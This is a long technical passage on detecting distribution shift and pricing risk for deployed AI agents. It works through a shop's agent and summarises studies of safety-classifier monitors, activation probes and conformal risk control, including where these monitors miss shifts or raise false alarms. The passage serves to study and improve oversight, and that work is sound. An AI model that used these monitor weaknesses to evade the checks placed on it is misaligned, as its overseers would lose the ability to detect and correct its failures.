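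A tiny score can also accompany a large loss. Suppose ordinary failures cost the shop an average of 1 dollar per action. The agent then starts taking a new action, which costs 100,000 dollars each time, once in every 10,000 actions. Expected loss rises to 11 dollars per action, but total variation is only about 0.0001. About 90% of windows of 1,000 actions would not contain the new action, so no score computed from them could reflect it. The shop would need about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing the new action once, and over that period the new action would cost an average of 300,000 dollars.

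The earlier bound on the change in risk, total variation times the range of costs, still holds here. But the shop can use it only if it knows the cost of the new action in advance and the old actions keep their failure rates. Without an assumption that links inputs to outcomes, any action might now always fail or never fail. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 100% whatever the score, so neither a high score nor a score of zero shows whether harm has risen.

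### Why unlabelled data cannot settle accuracy

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. It assumes that the operator has perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and outcomes and of the new distribution of inputs. Even then, the operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible set of outcome probabilities. If two sets fit equally well but differ for some inputs, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and the operator cannot tell from the data which set is true.

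Pure covariate shift among familiar inputs and pure label shift both meet the condition, but they can lead to very different answers. Suppose the shop records only whether each action was a deletion. In the past, deletions made up 5% of actions and half of all failures. Now they make up 15% of actions.

- Under covariate shift, deletions still fail 10% of the time and other actions 0.53% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.95%.
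- Under label shift, deletions still make up half of all failures and 4.5% of successes. Their share can reach 15% only if 23% of all actions now fail.

Both explanations fit the shop's data exactly. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with a mixture of two bell curves, and show that any method that is right under one type of shift is wrong under the other. Under label shift, the share of refunds would also have risen, to about 18%. A shop that recorded all four actions could therefore rule out label shift, but not a combination of changes.

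More unlabelled data do not remove the difficulty. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two candidate features where no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data shows which one to rely on. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, and calculate how many labelled new examples would solve the problem. For a fixed number of classes, halving the tolerated error in the cut-offs that decide which labels enter the set takes about four times as many examples.

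### Where scores have tracked accuracy

These results concern arbitrary shifts, and many real shifts are more regular. Garg and colleagues exploit this with a method that needs only a classifier's confidence in its answers:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled old data.
2. Find the confidence level below which the same share of old cases falls.
3. Count the share of new cases below that level, and use it as the estimate of the new error rate.

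If the shop's agent had failed in 1% of old cases, the cut-off would be the confidence level that 1% of those cases fell below. If 2% of new cases fell below it, the estimated failure rate for new cases would be 2%.

The method worked well in many experiments. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points for an estimate based on average confidence. On Amazon product reviews, the average error was 1.6 points. The method did worse when the new images showed varieties of an object absent from training, such as an unfamiliar kind of animal within a known group. The average error on the four collections of this type ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

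Garg and colleagues also tested an estimate based on the change in average confidence, a rough measure of the distance between old and new data. They used labelled shifts with only familiar varieties to fit a formula that converts this distance into accuracy. On unfamiliar varieties in one collection, the formula reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but the confidence cut-off had an error of 10.2 points without this fitting. A relation between distance and accuracy that holds for one kind of shift may therefore fail for another.

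*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison, covering ten methods, 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measures how well each method ranks the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect order and −1 means the reverse. The table shows three of the methods: the confidence cut-off, the agreement between different models, and a Wasserstein distance between the labels a model predicts on new data and the true labels of old data.

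| New data | Confidence cut-off | Agreement | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Photographs with new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Medical tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| Portraits of blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
| Chest X-rays of a difficult subgroup (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

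The correlation was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets for agreement and on 19 for the confidence cut-off. This is substantial evidence that label-free scores can be informative. But Wasserstein distance ranked the models almost perfectly on corrupted photographs and in nearly the reverse of the correct order on portraits of blond men.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the reversals. Blond hair correlated with being a woman in the training portraits, so the models confidently classified blond men as not blond. The new backgrounds in NICO++, by contrast, seem to have changed mainly the inputs and not their relation to the labels, and theory permits an estimate in that case.

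A good ranking could help the shop choose among several models, but the shop could not tell from it whether its own agent fails in 1% or 2% of cases. Estimates of the failure rate itself are still coarse relative to that difference. Even the 0.8-point error on ImageNet, one of the best results, is almost as large as the shop's entire failure rate.

Rare cases make the estimates worse, because a classifier trained mostly on common classes tends to be too confident about those and not confident enough about the rest. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the confidence separately for each class. Across 197 shifts in photographs and images of skin lesions, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points. In a harder test, where the new photographs came only from the two rarest classes,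 the error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points. The remaining error is still a serious weakness for an operator mainly worried about a rare action.

### Disagreement between retrained models

Some tests look for harmful shifts, which raise a model's error by more than a stated tolerance, instead of for any change. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built such a test, called Detectron, from models that try to contradict the deployed one:

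1. Train a new classifier on the old labelled data, and add a small reward for each new case on which it disagrees with the deployed model.
2. Keep the reward so small that disagreeing on every new case is worth less than getting one more old case right.
3. Train up to five such classifiers, and count the share of new cases on which at least one disagrees.
4. Repeat the procedure with unseen old cases in place of the new ones, and raise an alarm if disagreement on the new cases is unusually high by comparison.

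If a classifier can easily contradict the answers to new cases without making mistakes on old ones, the old data do not firmly determine those answers. The table compares Detectron's detection rate with that of a classifier trained to tell old data from new, both at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| New data | Number of cases | Detectron | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 10 | 37% | 3% |
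| | 50 | 83% | 4% |
| Medical tissue images (Camelyon17) | 10 | 97% | 11% |
| | 50 | 96% | 59% |
| Heart-disease patients | 10 | 24% | 15% |
| | 50 | 82% | 98% |

Detectron did much better on images, but not with 50 heart patients. A second version, which uses the uncertainty of the combined predictions, detected that shift in every trial. All three shifts lowered the deployed model's accuracy, so these detection rates don't show how well Detectron ignores harmless shifts. The method also assumes covariate shift. After the shop's database merger, the requests and actions would look the same as before, so the retrained models would not disagree more than before.

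An alarm can also fail because training did not find disagreement that was possible. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) criticises the formulas researchers use to reward disagreement and proposes a replacement. The replacement is equivalent to Detectron's formula unless there are more than two classes.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) sets a more demanding goal, which is to find a quantity that can be computed without labels and changes if and only if the model deteriorates. Garg and colleagues' argument implies that no quantity can do this for every possible shift, so any success depends on an assumption about which shifts occur.

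*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of harmful and harmless shifts. It studies models that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without retraining. The monitor briefly adjusts part of such a model to try to keep it correct on labelled old cases (the anchor set) while making it contradict its original answers on the new batch. These aims conflict more when the new batch resembles the old data, which keeps the error on the anchor set high. The error falls when the batch differs, so an unusually low anchor error triggers the alarm.

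Nguyen and colleagues report that, on 14 datasets, the monitor matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on harmless ones. The comparison somewhat favours their monitor, because they chose one of its settings using batches they knew had shifted. Their false-alarm guarantee covers only batches from the old distribution, not batches that have shifted harmlessly. With a 5% test and 99 calibration rounds, it limits the false-alarm rate to 6%. Their theorem that the anchor error will fall covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. Even so, the conflict between the two aims weakened as predicted on nine of the ten.

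### Tracking errors on a few labelled cases

Most of these assumptions are unnecessary if a small number of current outcomes are available. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the average loss since deployment with the historical loss plus a tolerance. It raises an alarm only when a lower confidence limit for that average exceeds an upper limit for the historical loss plus the tolerance. The operator can set the limits so that the chance of a false alarm over the system's life is at most, say, 5%, whatever kind of shift occurs.

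Zhang and colleagues save on human labels by adding labels from another model, such as a language model that acts as a judge. The judge may be wrong, so they use the human-checked cases to correct it:

estimated failure rate = judge's rate on unchecked cases + (human rate − judge's rate, both on checked cases)

Suppose the judge flags failures in 3% of 1,800 cases that humans haven't checked. In another 200 cases, it flags six failures, and humans confirm four of them and find no others. The estimated failure rate is 3% + (2% − 3%), or 2%. Its standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the 200 human checks alone, which is the improvement about 100 more human checks would give. With a useless judge, the estimate would still be right on average, but it could be noisier than the human checks alone.

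The method responds slowly to late shifts because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If the shop's failure rate were 1% for a year and then 2%, with a tolerance of half a point, the average would take another year to cross the limit. Restarting the average each quarter would speed up detection, but the operator would have to divide the 5% among the restarts.

The guarantee also requires a known maximum loss, which makes rare disasters hard to handle. With a maximum of 100,000 dollars, the simplest confidence limit that Zhang and colleagues describe, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs about 150 million labelled cases for a margin of error of 10 dollars per action. Other limits need fewer cases when losses vary little, but labels from ordinary cases still contain no information about the cost of an action the agent has not taken.

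### Weighting a shift by its cost

An operator who has old outcomes but no new ones can still weight a shift by how much harm the affected items cause. Garg and colleagues estimate the new error rate under covariate shift by multiplying each past error by its density ratio, q/p, and averaging the results. The same calculation works for dollar losses. In the original example, each past deletion counts three times and each past look-up 0.8 times, which gives the correct failure rate of 1.99%.

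For the three shifts in the first table, the estimated changes are +0.99, +0.04 and −0.19 percentage points. Unlike a divergence, this estimate can be negative, so it distinguishes helpful shifts from harmful ones. It covers only the mix effect, not changes in the actions' failure rates.

Reweighting also adds noise, since a few past cases may count many times. By a common rule of thumb, n reweighted cases are worth about n/(1 + χ²) ordinary ones. With the shop's χ² of 0.22, 10,000 past cases are worth about 8,200. If an action rose from 0.1% to 10% of traffic, χ² would be about 9.8 and the same 10,000 cases would be worth only about 925.

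A new action has no past cases to reweight, so someone has to supply its cost. If the shop had listed the cost of the rare action as 100,000 dollars, the action's share of 0.0001 would have added 10 dollars to the expected cost per action, whereas it barely changes the total variation. So it makes sense to list the agent's most expensive possible actions before it takes any of them.

### The smallest intolerable shift

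The stability analysis of Namkoong and colleagues starts from an intolerable loss and finds the smallest distribution shift that produces it. For the shop, the smallest KL(Q‖P) that doubles the failure rate to 2% is 0.074. The table shows the exponential reweighting that attains this value, where θ is about 12.82 and Z is the sum of the reweighted shares.

| Action | Historical share (p) | Failure rate (r) | Multiplier e^(θr) | Share × multiplier | New share |
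|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.50 | 0.1% | 1.013 | 0.506 | 0.422 |
| Answer | 0.30 | 0.5% | 1.066 | 0.320 | 0.266 |
| Refund | 0.15 | 2% | 1.292 | 0.194 | 0.161 |
| Delete a record | 0.05 | 10% | 3.605 | 0.180 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | Z = 1.200 | 1.00 |

To see why no smaller shift would do, call these new shares Q*. By construction, ln(q*/p) = θr − ln Z for every action. For any other distribution Q with a failure rate of at least 2%,

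KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) + θ × (failure rate under Q) − ln Z

The first term on the right is never negative, and the failure rate is at least 0.02, so KL(Q‖P) is at least 0.02θ − ln Z = 0.2565 − 0.1827 = 0.074, which is KL(Q*‖P).

An operator can use this number to compare designs before deployment. For example, if human review halved the failure rate of deletions to 5%, the smallest shift that brought the overall failure rate to 2% would have a KL divergence of about 0.35, almost five times as large as without the review. In that shift, deletions would make up about 29% of all actions.

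The number depends heavily on what the shift may change. The value of 0.074 assumes that each type of action keeps its failure rate. If the shift may change failure rates as well, the smallest one simply doubles the frequency of failures and scales down the successes to match. Its KL divergence, computed over actions and outcomes together, is

0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039

This is about a nineteenth of the earlier value, and the visible mix of actions would change by a total variation of only 0.006. An agent that looks stable when only its mix of actions can change may therefore be fragile when its failure rates can change too.

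The result also depends on whether the history includes rare disasters. The analysis leaves out the 100,000-dollar action if it has never occurred. If it had occurred once in a million actions, a shift with a KL divergence of only about 0.0004 could make it a hundred times as common and raise the expected loss from about 1.10 to 11 dollars.

A high loss limit also makes stability much harder to estimate from a sample. For losses with an exponential tail, Namkoong and colleagues' formula implies that halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data when the limit is twice the average loss. In the worst case, with a limit of ten times the average, it takes about a thousand times as much.

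## Risk models for AI agents under shift

An operator can include a shift score as an input to the risk model, so that a higher score changes the predicted failure rate. Alternatively, the operator can keep the score outside the model as a check on its predictions, and respond to a high score with human review, tighter limits on the agent or a fresh sample of outcomes.

A model that uses the score as an input can learn how much weight to give it only from past shifts. Suppose that in every past shift at the shop, deletions replaced look-ups, and a total variation of 0.10 came with a rise of 0.99 percentage points in the failure rate. The model would learn to add about 0.1 points for every 0.01 of total variation. If look-ups now replaced refunds in 10% of actions, the total variation would again be 0.10, and the model would predict a failure rate of 1.99%, although the true rate would be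 0.81%. The model would also miss the doubling of failures after the database merger, because the score for that shift was zero. A longer log of actions helps little, because the sample size for this weight is the number of distinct shifts, and a shop with a million past actions may have been through only three or four.

A score used as a check doesn't need such a weight, but it doesn't estimate how wrong the model is or in which direction. The operator also has to choose a threshold and decide what to do when the score exceeds it.

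### Drift features inside a risk score

*SHIFT-JEV*, published in October 2026, compares the two uses directly. Its models choose one answer from a list of options, and a separate risk score predicts whether the choice is wrong. That score is a logistic regression on signals such as the probability of the top option, its lead over the second and the number of options. The researchers fitted it to familiar tasks and to two "proxy" shifts that they did not use for testing. The system answers only when the risk score is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on labelled data so that an upper confidence limit for the error rate among answered cases stayed below a target.

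An earlier design also gave the regression each input's distance from the reference data. The final design uses that distance only to choose which threshold to apply to the score. Each row of the table shows how many of 27 tests had an error rate among answered cases above the target.

| Model | Target error rate | Drift outside the score | Drift inside the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5% | 0 | 2 |
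| | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| | 20% | 12 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% | 0 | 5 |
| | 10% | 6 | 9 |
| | 20% | 3 | 5 |

Over the three targets, violations rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Part of that difference arises because the final design answered 0.0% and 1.4% of the shifted inputs at the 5% target, so it could make almost no errors there. Without the 5% target, violations rose from 16 to 18 and from 9 to 14. The 27 tests also reuse the same questions across three training runs, so they are not independent. The evidence against putting drift inside the score is consistent but modest.

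The earlier design, which included drift in the score, was also unstable. At the 10% target, the smaller model answered an average of 27.5% of inputs, but the standard deviation across training runs was 24 points, compared with 6.6 points for the final design. A risk score based on distance alone was little or no better than chance at ranking errors, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.50.

According to the researchers, a regression fitted to two proxy shifts predicts that answers to unfamiliar inputs are usually wrong. That pattern held for a set of bank queries with 77 possible intents, where the smaller model was right only 19% of the time. It failed for general-knowledge questions, which the model often answered wrongly with high confidence even though they resembled the familiar data.

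Using drift outside the score did not help much either. Choosing a threshold by distance almost never changed the number of violations. Applying the stricter of two thresholds to every input, regardless of distance, reduced total violations from 16 to 7 and from 9 to 4. At the 10% target, the larger model then answered 52.7% of shifted inputs, down from 60.1%. These results suggest that the stricter threshold helped more than the drift check, but the researchers found this rule after looking at the results, so it needs a new test.

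Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm on the whole stream had clearer effects, compared with a simpler system that never switches. The share of general-knowledge question streams that exceeded a 10% error rate after the shift fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. For streams of requests that often matched none of the offered options, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, because the few answers it still gave were no safer.

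Detection also depends on the type of check. When only the frequencies of the correct answers changed, detectors based on confidence or embeddings detected at most 1% of the shifts, while a chi-squared test on the predicted labels detected 95% for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one. But the smaller model was right about 90% of the time on those streams, compared with 78.5% on its familiar mixture of tasks, so an operator would have been wrong to treat every alarm as a sign of higher risk.

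### Monitoring a safety classifier

Many agents depend on a safety classifier, a second model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored four of these classifiers with a KS test that compared each classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. Each of the 800 prompt streams began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreak prompts or prompts with an adversarial suffix.

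The monitor passed in 86.8% of the streams, meaning it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the alarm came after an average of 39.7 shifted prompts. Every shifted stream set off an alarm at some point, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream.

These figures measure detection of a constructed change in scores, not detection of lost accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so a classifier would set off the alarm by correctly giving the harmful prompts high scores.

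The average delay also varied widely by classifier and type of shift. For paraphrased requests, the delay was 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small text classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier built on a language model. For adversarial suffixes, it was longer with DeBERTa, at 37 prompts, than with ShieldGemma, at 28. An operator therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will hold for another.

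All the prompts after the change point were shifted, which is the easiest case to detect. In a separate simulation, where shifted prompts made up a fifth of traffic, the KS monitor took about 365 prompts to raise an alarm. At 12% of traffic, it took about 1,400 and detected 55% of the shifts. A CUSUM chart, which accumulates small deviations, detected the 12% shift every time, after an average of 88 prompts.

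Ordinary variety in the traffic caused a different problem, false alarms. Leong used one classifier to score harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative mixture brought it down to 2.6%. The CUSUM chart's false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run of the experiment but stayed below 7% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

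### Monitors that read a model's activations

Another kind of monitor uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally before it produces an output. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on features extracted from the activations of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicts whether the agent's next step requires a tool, and the other predicts whether a tool call is low, medium or high risk.

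The probes were trained on one collection of agent runs and applied, without retraining or adjusting thresholds, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with different tools and formats. On unseen runs from the original collection, the tool-need probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. On the new benchmark, it was right 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma.

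The agreement rates may reflect a change in the mix of steps rather than successful transfer. The error rates reported for the two agents imply that about 88% of the benchmark's steps required a tool. A monitor that always predicted "tool needed" would therefore have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma one. The probes may still carry useful information, since they could rank steps well even with a badly placed threshold, but the agreement rates alone do not establish this. Tatsat and Shater conclude that the thresholds need recalibration on new tools.

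The risk probe transferred less well, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of mapping one set of tools onto another's risk levels. On the original data, the probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, only slightly more accurate than always predicting "low", because 89% of the tool calls were low-risk. It identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

The agents' errors changed more than the probes' accuracy. On the original data, GPT-OSS missed 34.2% of the tool calls it should have made and made unnecessary calls in 7.7% of the steps that required none. On the new benchmark, it missed 10.8% and made unnecessary calls in 56.3%. An operator relying on a risk model fitted to the original data would have prepared mainly for missed calls and not for such frequent unnecessary ones.

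### Density-ratio reweighting

An alternative to giving the risk model a shift score is to reweight past cases by their density ratios, which gave the shop the correct failure rate of 1.99%. With the shop's ratios of 0.8, 1, 1 and 3, 10,000 reweighted past actions carry about as much information as 8,200 equally weighted ones. This effective sample size is (Σ w)² / Σ w², where w is the weight of each past case.

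This figure overstates how precisely the shop can estimate the failure rate, because the formula uses only the weights and ignores which cases failed. Half of the past failures were deletions, which each count three times. The standard error of the reweighted failure rate is about 0.22 percentage points, the same as the shop would get from about 3,900 cases drawn from current traffic.

Reweighting fails when the agent takes actions that are absent from the old data and when failure rates change, but only the first problem can show up in the weights. When the new discount codes make up 2% of traffic, the exact weights of the past cases average 0.98 instead of 1, because the old data cannot represent that 2%.

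With four actions, the shop can compute the ratios by counting. For text, an operator usually estimates them with a classifier that separates old cases from new ones. Leong tried this on the four safety classifiers, using each prompt's embedding. The aim was to repair prediction sets, lists of plausible labels designed to contain the true label 90% of the time.

For three of the four, the method failed without any visible error. The old-versus-new classifier separated the two samples perfectly, so it gave every old case a ratio close to zero. Leong had limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so they all ended up at 0.1, which is equivalent to no reweighting. The effective sample size was then 300 out of 300, which an operator could easily mistake for an ideal result.

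Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the ratios fixed this on a set of real jailbreak prompts. The share of prediction sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard, another safety classifier built on a language model, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again.

A control experiment helps explain the collapse. Leong randomly split prompts from a single distribution into "old" and "new" groups and trained the same kind of classifier on embeddings from one of the affected models. The classifier labelled 94% of its training cases correctly but did no better than chance on unseen ones. When embeddings have more coordinates than there are training cases, a classifier can fit accidental differences and indicate a shift where none exists. An operator can detect this by testing the classifier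 on held-out cases before using its ratios.

Even accurate ratios might not have worked in this experiment. All the old cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the outcomes changed as well as the inputs, and reweighting harmless examples adds no information about harmful ones.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses past runs with known outcomes to decide which new runs an agent may complete on its own. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. For a loss that is 1 if a run does harm and 0 otherwise, the procedure is:

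1. Give each past run a risk score, and record whether the run did harm.
2. For each possible threshold, count the harmful runs that scored at or below it. These are the ones the agent would have completed on its own.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by the number of past runs plus 1.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the result is no more than the target.

With 999 past runs and a target of 1%, the shop could use the highest threshold that lets through at most nine harmful runs. With fewer than 99 past runs, no threshold would qualify, because the added 1 alone would put the rate above the target.

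The guarantee limits the average probability that the next run will be both accepted and harmful to at most 1%. Because this limit is a share of all runs, not just accepted ones, up to 2% of accepted runs may be harmful if only half of all runs are accepted.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the past runs and the next one is equally likely. The next run is therefore no more likely to be harmful than a run picked at random from the whole set. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next run does harm. If deletions triple after calibration, the next run is not like a random draw from the set, so the guarantee no longer applies.

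Actions within a run may depend on one another, because the method treats the whole run as one case. Opoku and Banahene combine the risk scores S of the individual steps into

run score = 1 − Π (1 − S)

so three steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give a run score of 0.32. They show why calibrating on the final answer alone is not enough. Suppose 1% of runs are accepted and end in a visibly wrong answer, while another 2% are accepted with a plausible answer that rests on a wrong tool result. A limit on wrong answers controls only the 1%.

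The researchers report that whole-run calibration kept accepted failures below the target in simulated tool chains, retrieval tests and a live agent benchmark. They also report that calibration on final answers could miss failures in retrieval and tool use. In the simulations, they knew which steps had failed. An operator would need people or automatic checks to label the failed steps, and mistakes in those labels would affect the threshold.

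One way to handle drift is to give more weight to past runs that resemble the current one, and to treat the resulting threshold as fragile when the effective sample size is small. But if a database merger made deletion runs three times as likely to do harm, a new deletion run would still look like earlier ones and receive the old threshold.

### Adapting the threshold online

An online method changes the threshold as outcomes arrive. In the usual version of adaptive conformal inference, each harmful accepted run tightens the threshold, and every other run loosens it slightly. With a 1% target, one failure tightens it by as much as 99 other runs loosen it, so the threshold settles only when about one run in a hundred fails. That rate is an average over a long period, and the threshold may be too loose for weeks after a sudden shift, especially if customers take that long to report failures.

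*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested both the fixed and the adaptive methods on open-weight language models that extracted names, answered questions and filled in structured records. The table shows how often the error rate among released outputs exceeded the target.

| Shift | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Later part of the same dataset | 15 of 25 settings | 1 of 25 settings |
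| Another dataset for the same task | 14 of 16 transfers | 14 of 16 transfers |

A third test gradually added more difficult cases. The share of settings with violations rose from 8% to 56% with a fixed threshold but stayed below 12% with an adaptive one. Adaptation evidently helped with moderate shifts, though the paper's printed formula moves the threshold the wrong way, loosening it after high losses. If this is not just a misprint, part of the improvement may come from thresholds that drifted towards withholding nearly everything.

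The failures across datasets have a simpler cause. The models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%, and the target was 10%. Kotte derives how many outputs any method would have to withhold. If a share e of all outputs is wrong and the target for released outputs is t, then even if every withheld output was wrong,

share withheld ≥ (e − t) / (1 − t)

For the new datasets, this is between 33% and 82%. Changing how quickly the threshold adapted did not help, and Kotte tried seven speeds.

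The same calculation gives a less extreme result for the shop. To bring a failure rate of 1.99% back to 1%, a perfect risk score would have to withhold only 1% of actions. If the shop knows only the type of action, it would have to hand about 11% of all actions to a person, or nearly three-quarters of its deletions. The difference arises because a risk score based only on action type can't separate bad deletions from good ones.

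A different monitor had no violations on the same 16 transfers. It releases an output only when the evidence so far supports the target, and it requires data on whether both released and withheld outputs were correct. Kotte proves that if the data may shift in any way, no method that ever releases an output can guarantee the target using outcomes only from released outputs. A team that sends risky deletions to a person should therefore record what the agent would have done and whether it would have been a mistake.

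### Pricing insurance for agent losses

An insurer faces the same problem when it sets a premium. The basic premium is the expected number of losses times their average cost, plus an amount for expenses, profit and uncertainty. Suppose the shop's agent takes 24,000 actions a year and each failure costs 50 dollars. At the historical failure rate of 1%, expected losses are 12,000 dollars a year. If the rise in deletions lasts all year, expected losses are 23,880 dollars, and if deletions also fail three times as often, they are 59,880 dollars. An insurer that charged 15,000 dollars would lose money in both cases.

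Insurers normally cope with uncertain losses by pooling many customers. If failures at 100 similar shops are independent, the total would be about 24,000 a year, typically varying by only about 155, and the insurer's annual bill would be close to 1.2 million dollars. But if all the shops rent the same model and an update doubles its failure rate, the bill rises by another 1.2 million dollars, and adding more shops increases the extra loss.

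Pooling would also be the quickest way to build up a loss history. To be 95% confident that a severe failure happens less than once in 100,000 actions, an insurer needs to observe about 300,000 actions without one. A single shop would take twelve and a half years, far longer than it is likely to keep the same model, tools and instructions. A hundred shops would take less than seven weeks, but only if their agents fail at the same rate, which is most plausible when they run the same model. Shops that run the same model, however, are also the most likely to suffer losses together.

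When claims are scarce, an insurer could set prices using traces, the logs of what the agent does. It would estimate a failure rate for each type of action and multiply it by the cost of a failure. At 50 dollars per failure, the charge before expenses would be 5 cents for a look-up, 25 cents for an answer, 1 dollar for a refund and 5 dollars for a deletion. The insurer could apply the same charges to a new customer with a different mix of actions, and each customer's bill would change with its mix from month to month. This method works like density-ratio reweighting and has the same weakness. The charge for a deletion would still be 5 dollars after the database merger, even if the merger changed how often deletions fail.

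An insurer can test such prices on customers whose data it did not use to set them. That test measures how often failures occur, but it may not show what they cost. If the insurer assumes 50 dollars per failure both when it sets the price and when it calculates the test customers' losses, the two will agree even if the assumption is badly wrong. At 50 dollars per failure, expected losses with this month's mix are about 1 dollar per action. If a wrongful deletion really costs 500 dollars, they are 7.75 dollars. To find out which figure is right, the insurer needs settled claims or a careful estimate of what a lost record costs a business.

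An insurer without a stable history could instead observe changes and respond to them. It could require access to logs and a monthly sample of checked outcomes, which would reveal the changed failure rate that the action counts miss, and it could reprice often. When the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.99%, the shop's expected losses grow by 990 dollars a month, so a premium set annually could fall short by as much as 11,880 dollars, and one set monthly by about 990 dollars. But frequent repricing returns the risk of shift to the shop, which would be insured against an unlucky month but not against an agent that gets worse. Repricing also lags when conditions keep changing. Annual refitting on subprime loans, for example, removed less than half of the error for 2006.

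An insurer can use scenarios instead of past claims to estimate losses that could hit many customers at once. If it gives the faulty model update a 5% chance each year, the scenario adds 600 dollars to each shop's expected losses. At 20%, it adds 2,400 dollars. The insurer cannot tell from past claims which probability is right, and its price will not account for updates that nobody thought of. It would also need access to the full 1.2 million dollars in the year the update arrived.

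An insurer can limit its losses without a forecast by capping payouts. If the policy pays at most 20,000 dollars per shop per year, the insurer can't lose more than 2 million dollars on the 100 shops, whatever their agents do. In the update scenario, each shop would have losses of 24,000 dollars. The insurer would pay 2 million dollars, which is 800,000 more than in a normal year, and the shops would bear the remaining 400,000 dollars of losses.
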